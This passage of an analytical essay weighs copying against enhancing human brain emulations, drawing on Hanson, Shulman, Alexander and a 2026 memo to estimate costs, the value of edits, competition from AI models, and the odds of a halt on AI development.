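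Choosing the right person to scan would add far more to an emulation's intelligence than early edits could. If the owners tested 100 random volunteers with a perfect IQ test, they could expect the best to score about 2.51 standard deviations, or 38 points, above average. By the earlier estimates, the best of 100 random changes to one brain would add at most 1.8 points. Testing living volunteers is also cheap, while eight hours of testing for a single altered emulation would cost $320,000.

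Copying also spreads the cost of training. A 2,000-hour course for one emulation would cost $80 million at $40,000 an hour. If the owners save a snapshot at the end and start 1,000 workers from it, each worker's share is $80,000, the price of running one worker for two hours. Hanson compared this in 1994 to selling software, where the seller recovers a large initial cost by charging more for each copy than it costs to make. He later added that employers would want trainees to vary a lot and workers to vary very little. Ten copies could take ten different courses, and the owners could then make workers only from the most successful one, so that every worker would benefit from a good course and a bad one would waste only one trainee's time.

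Snapshots also let every worker start fresh. Alexander's example is a surgeon who doesn't need to remember the previous day's operations. The hospital lets her sleep well once and saves her state in the morning. When a copy gets tired, it finishes its operation, and the rested version takes over. Alexander quotes figures from Hanson's book showing that mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1% a minute. If the decline is steady, a copy working for an hour averages 3% below its peak, and one working for eight hours without a break averages 24% below.

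Shulman thinks that restarting workers at their peak could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three. He calls these short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work. Much of the saving comes from not using computing for sleep and leisure. A spur that stops at the end of its shift uses one hour of computing for every hour of work, while an emulation that works 12 hours a day uses two and one that works eight hours a day uses three.

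When a spur ends, whatever it has learned is lost. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot once the worker has absorbed the background. A lawyer could spend 30 hours reading the documents in a case, after which 50 copies could each draft a different part of the argument. This works less well if the copies need to learn from one another while they work.

### Hanson's forecast of clans and tweaks

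In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects competition to take copying to an extreme, with most wages going to the 1,000 most productive clans. A clan is his term for all the copies of one original person. People would know each of these clans by a single name, such as "John", and its members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

Copies of able minds would earn low wages. In a 1994 article, Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who will agree to another copy of herself as long as its wages can support a life worth living. If even a few lawyers think this way, each will keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest that any of them will accept. Many of the other lawyers would then lose their jobs, and a large share of all contract lawyers would be copies of one woman. In his book, Hanson estimates that the same thing will happen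 across almost the whole economy by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks. Nearly all wages would then be within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware.

The thousand tweaks make workers more competitive, but Hanson doesn't expect them to produce minds of a new kind. One reason is that he doubts people will understand brains well enough to reorganise them. Another is that innovation would matter less than it does now, though still greatly. Factories could make new workers as fast as other equipment, so the economy might double every few weeks just by adding more of everything. He also expects the era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it.

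Hanson's typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a person, so a year or two would give neuroscientists in his scenario 1,000 to 2,000 years of subjective time, and they could study emulated brains that run as fast as they do. The brain would have to be extremely tangled for that much research to fail. But early emulations are estimated to run at no more than about five times human speed, which would give the same researchers only five to ten years. At that speed, his forecast of few deep changes is more plausible, but his forecast of an economy that doubles every few weeks is much less plausible.

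Alexander expects tweaks to go further than Hanson does, because researchers could test them on thousands of copies. He imagines employers applying stimulants to selected parts of the brain, suppressing sexual desire, and controlling the reward centres until workers could think only about their jobs. These changes would mainly affect what the copies want and how long they concentrate. They would not necessarily improve reasoning, and the measured benefits of stimulants in people are small. Alexander's argument is therefore a better reason to expect many tweaks than to expect a large rise in intelligence.

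### Where copying stops helping

Extra workers can't speed up steps that have to happen in order. If s is the share of a job that one worker must do step by step, and N copies divide the rest equally, Amdahl's law (a rule from computer engineering) gives

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a software project would take one copy of the woman 10,000 hours, and 1,000 of those hours go to decisions that each depend on the one before. A thousand copies would finish in 1,000 + 9,000/1,000, or 1,009 hours, which is 9.9 times as fast. Another thousand copies would save only four and a half hours, though they would waste little money if the owners paused them when idle. An edit that made the first thousand work 10% faster at everything would save 92 hours, and running them at five times human speed would save over 800.

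A thousand copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy estimates the cost of a bridge, with a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the correlation between copies' errors, ρ, is 0.5, averaging the estimates of 1,000 copies reduces the error by 29%. Averaging the estimates of two equally good engineers whose errors were unrelated would do just as well. Copies that have just started from the same snapshot would probably have a higher correlation than 0.5, since they share all their training and prejudices.

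Hanson noted in 1994 that this lack of variety could hurt a family of copies in creative trades. But he thought uniform workers might have an advantage in a field like contract law, because a client who has hired one copy knows what to expect from the others.

Giving the copies different experiences would make their mistakes less alike, but Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist for that task. If the owners keep restarting every copy from one central version, they lose most of what the specialists discover, which Hanson expects to greatly reduce innovation. The specialists could still write down what they learned, but reading their notes wouldn't replace practice.

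Finally, a copy can become more able than the person scanned only through further learning. If ability followed a bell curve, about eight of the world's 8 billion people would be more than six standard deviations above average, which corresponds to an IQ above 190. This is only a rough guide to the limit, because IQ tests can't reliably measure scores that high and ability in a particular job may not follow a bell curve.

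Searching more widely for people to scan also has diminishing returns. The best of a million people would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of all 8 billion about 6.4. Testing 8,000 times as many people would add only about 23 IQ points. The best person in the world might also refuse a scan that destroys the brain. Owners who already had copies of someone near the top of this range would gain little by choosing again, so they would have to improve the mind they had.

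### What an improvement is worth

Copying also makes improvement more valuable, because every copy can have the same edit. Running 1,000 copies of the woman for 2,000 hours a year at $40,000 an hour would cost

1,000 × 2,000 × $40,000 = $80 billion a year

If an edit made each copy 5% more productive, the owners would get about $4 billion of extra work a year, assuming the work is worth what it costs. With only one copy, the same edit would be worth $4 million a year.

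Let R be the cost of finding the edit, q the chance of success, g the fractional gain in productivity, N the number of copies, H the hours each works in a year, c the hourly cost, and T the number of years the owners benefit. Looking for the edit is worthwhile if

q · g · N · H · c · T > R

If nearly all the money goes on running test copies for a total of h hours, then R = c · h. The hourly cost cancels out, leaving

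q · g · N · H · T > h

Searching for an edit is worthwhile only if the hours of extra work that owners can expect from it exceed the hours they spend searching. Cheaper chips favour improvement only because owners would probably run more copies. Suppose a search uses 25,000 hours, which cost $1 billion, and has a one-in-four chance of finding a 5% gain that lasts five years. If each copy works 2,000 hours a year, the search breaks even with 25,000 / (0.25 × 0.05 × 2,000 × 5), or 200, copies.

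If the 5% gain is certain, the time needed to recover the $1 billion depends only on the number of copies:

| Copies | Yearly running cost | Yearly value of a 5% gain | Time to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.8 billion | $40 million | 25 years |
| 100 | $8 billion | $400 million | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | $80 billion | $4 billion | 3 months |
| 10,000 | $800 billion | $40 billion | 9 days |

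The same condition applies to the selection search for 30 IQ points. In 2010 Garett Jones and Joel Schneider found that each extra IQ point was associated with about 1% higher wages. Nobody knows whether higher IQ causes the higher wages, or whether the relationship holds for gains this large, but if both are true, 30 points would be worth about $24 billion a year to the owners of 1,000 copies. The forty-generation search would cost them $1.3 billion and pay for itself in about three weeks. With three-month trials to catch slow damage, it would cost about $36 billion and take 18 months to pay for itself. The owners of 20 copies would need 75 years to recover the $36 billion.

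Early owners might well have only 20 copies. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo that the LessWrong user djbinder worked on with an AI model, is the source of the computing requirements used here. It estimates that AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s will exist by the end of 2026. Running a thousand copies at the same time would take half of that supply, or 20 million H100s, so one per cent of it would run 20 copies.

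An edit's value also depends on how long its owners can keep it from rivals. If rivals get it after a month, the $4 billion gain shrinks to about $330 million. Shulman warns that an improved emulation that copied itself as much as possible would drive down its own wages, leaving little money for further research. Piracy would be especially tempting, because wages are a much larger business cost than software. He thinks a clan with shared, stable values could limit its own numbers and keep the profits. Hanson replies that property rights and contracts, which people already use, would achieve most of this more cheaply.

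Rapid growth raises the return that research on improving minds must beat, but this is at least partly offset by growth in the number of copies that could use the resulting edit. If the economy doubled every month, an investor could turn $1 into $4,096 in a year by paying for more copies, so a year-long research project would have to return more than that. If the owners kept their share of the market, the number of copies that could use the edit would also have grown 4,096-fold by the end of the project.

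Copying is therefore the better investment at first, while there are few copies, the work divides easily, and owners can still find people to scan who are more able than those already copied. Improvement becomes better once the fleet is large and its minds are already near the limit of human ability, or when a project is held up by steps that only one mind can work on at a time. But a bad edit would spread through the fleet as easily as a good one, so owners would need to test each edit for longer as the number of copies grew.

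### Competition from AI

All these comparisons assume that somebody wants to hire emulations. Hanson assumes in his book that when emulations arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability, leaving plenty of work for copied people. Alexander doubted this in 2016, pointing out that people usually build a machine before they understand the biology it replaces. For example, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane did not flap its wings, and cars don't have artificial muscles.

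Hanson's view of AI seems to have shifted, but his current forecast is unclear. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he put human-level AI at least a century away. Later, on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he discussed reaching it in 60 to 90 years. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, an essay from around the time of the early language model GPT-3, he guessed that emulations were "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. Foresight Institute recordings show that he was still giving talks on *The Age of Em* in 2026. That year, one of his readers remarked that he no longer seemed to think human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and asked him why.

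The 2026 memo predicts that AI will easily outcompete emulations. A language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, using about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words). The emulated woman would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, so her document would cost roughly a million times as much. The 20,000 chips that run her could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The memo acknowledges that these comparisons are imperfect, and the cost of one document is a poor guide to the cost of a project that takes months. But a modest enhancement would barely narrow such a large gap. If researchers doubled the woman's productivity, her work would still cost 20 to 100 times as much as a senior professional's.

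AI would also be easier to improve than an emulation. Engineers choose the structure of an AI system and can change it or train a new one. An enhanced emulation would keep most of the structure that evolution gave the woman's brain, including large parts that have nothing to do with abstract thought, and it would be competing with AI that was improving at the same time.

Her owners could try to avoid the cost by distillation, which means training a smaller artificial network to imitate her. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate, from 2020, is that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities. The memo's efficient emulation uses about 300 to 1,000 times as many. If memory and price fell by the same factor, an hour of her work would cost between $40 and $130, less than a professional charges. However, according to the memo, distillation is plausible only for predicting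 her next few seconds of behaviour. It is much less certain that a distilled copy would develop as she would over months or years, and finding out might require running the full emulation for years.

The memo concludes that an emulation's value must come from being a particular human being, with that person's identity and values. For example, a family might want to talk to a woman they knew, or a foundation might trust only her to run it. Directly enhancing her emulation could hurt this kind of business, because each edit would give customers who are paying for that particular woman a reason to doubt that the emulation is still her.

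Enhanced emulations would have a better chance if governments stopped the development of more capable AI and kept it stopped. Emulations would then compete only with people and existing AI, and the halt might leave many chips free to run them. The memo's author offers guesses that are little more than illustrations: a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that politics would permit a halt, or 1% overall.

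The halt would also have to outlast the year or so needed to build the first human emulation. If it had a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, it would survive that year with a probability of

(11/12)¹² ≈ 0.35

The forty-generation search with long trials would take another two years at five times human speed. The chance that the halt would last three years is (11/12)³⁶, or about 4%. For a 50% chance, the monthly risk of collapse would have to fall to about 2%. Governments would also have to allow the AI needed to build emulations, and treat an enhanced emulation differently from any other software that was becoming more intelligent than people.
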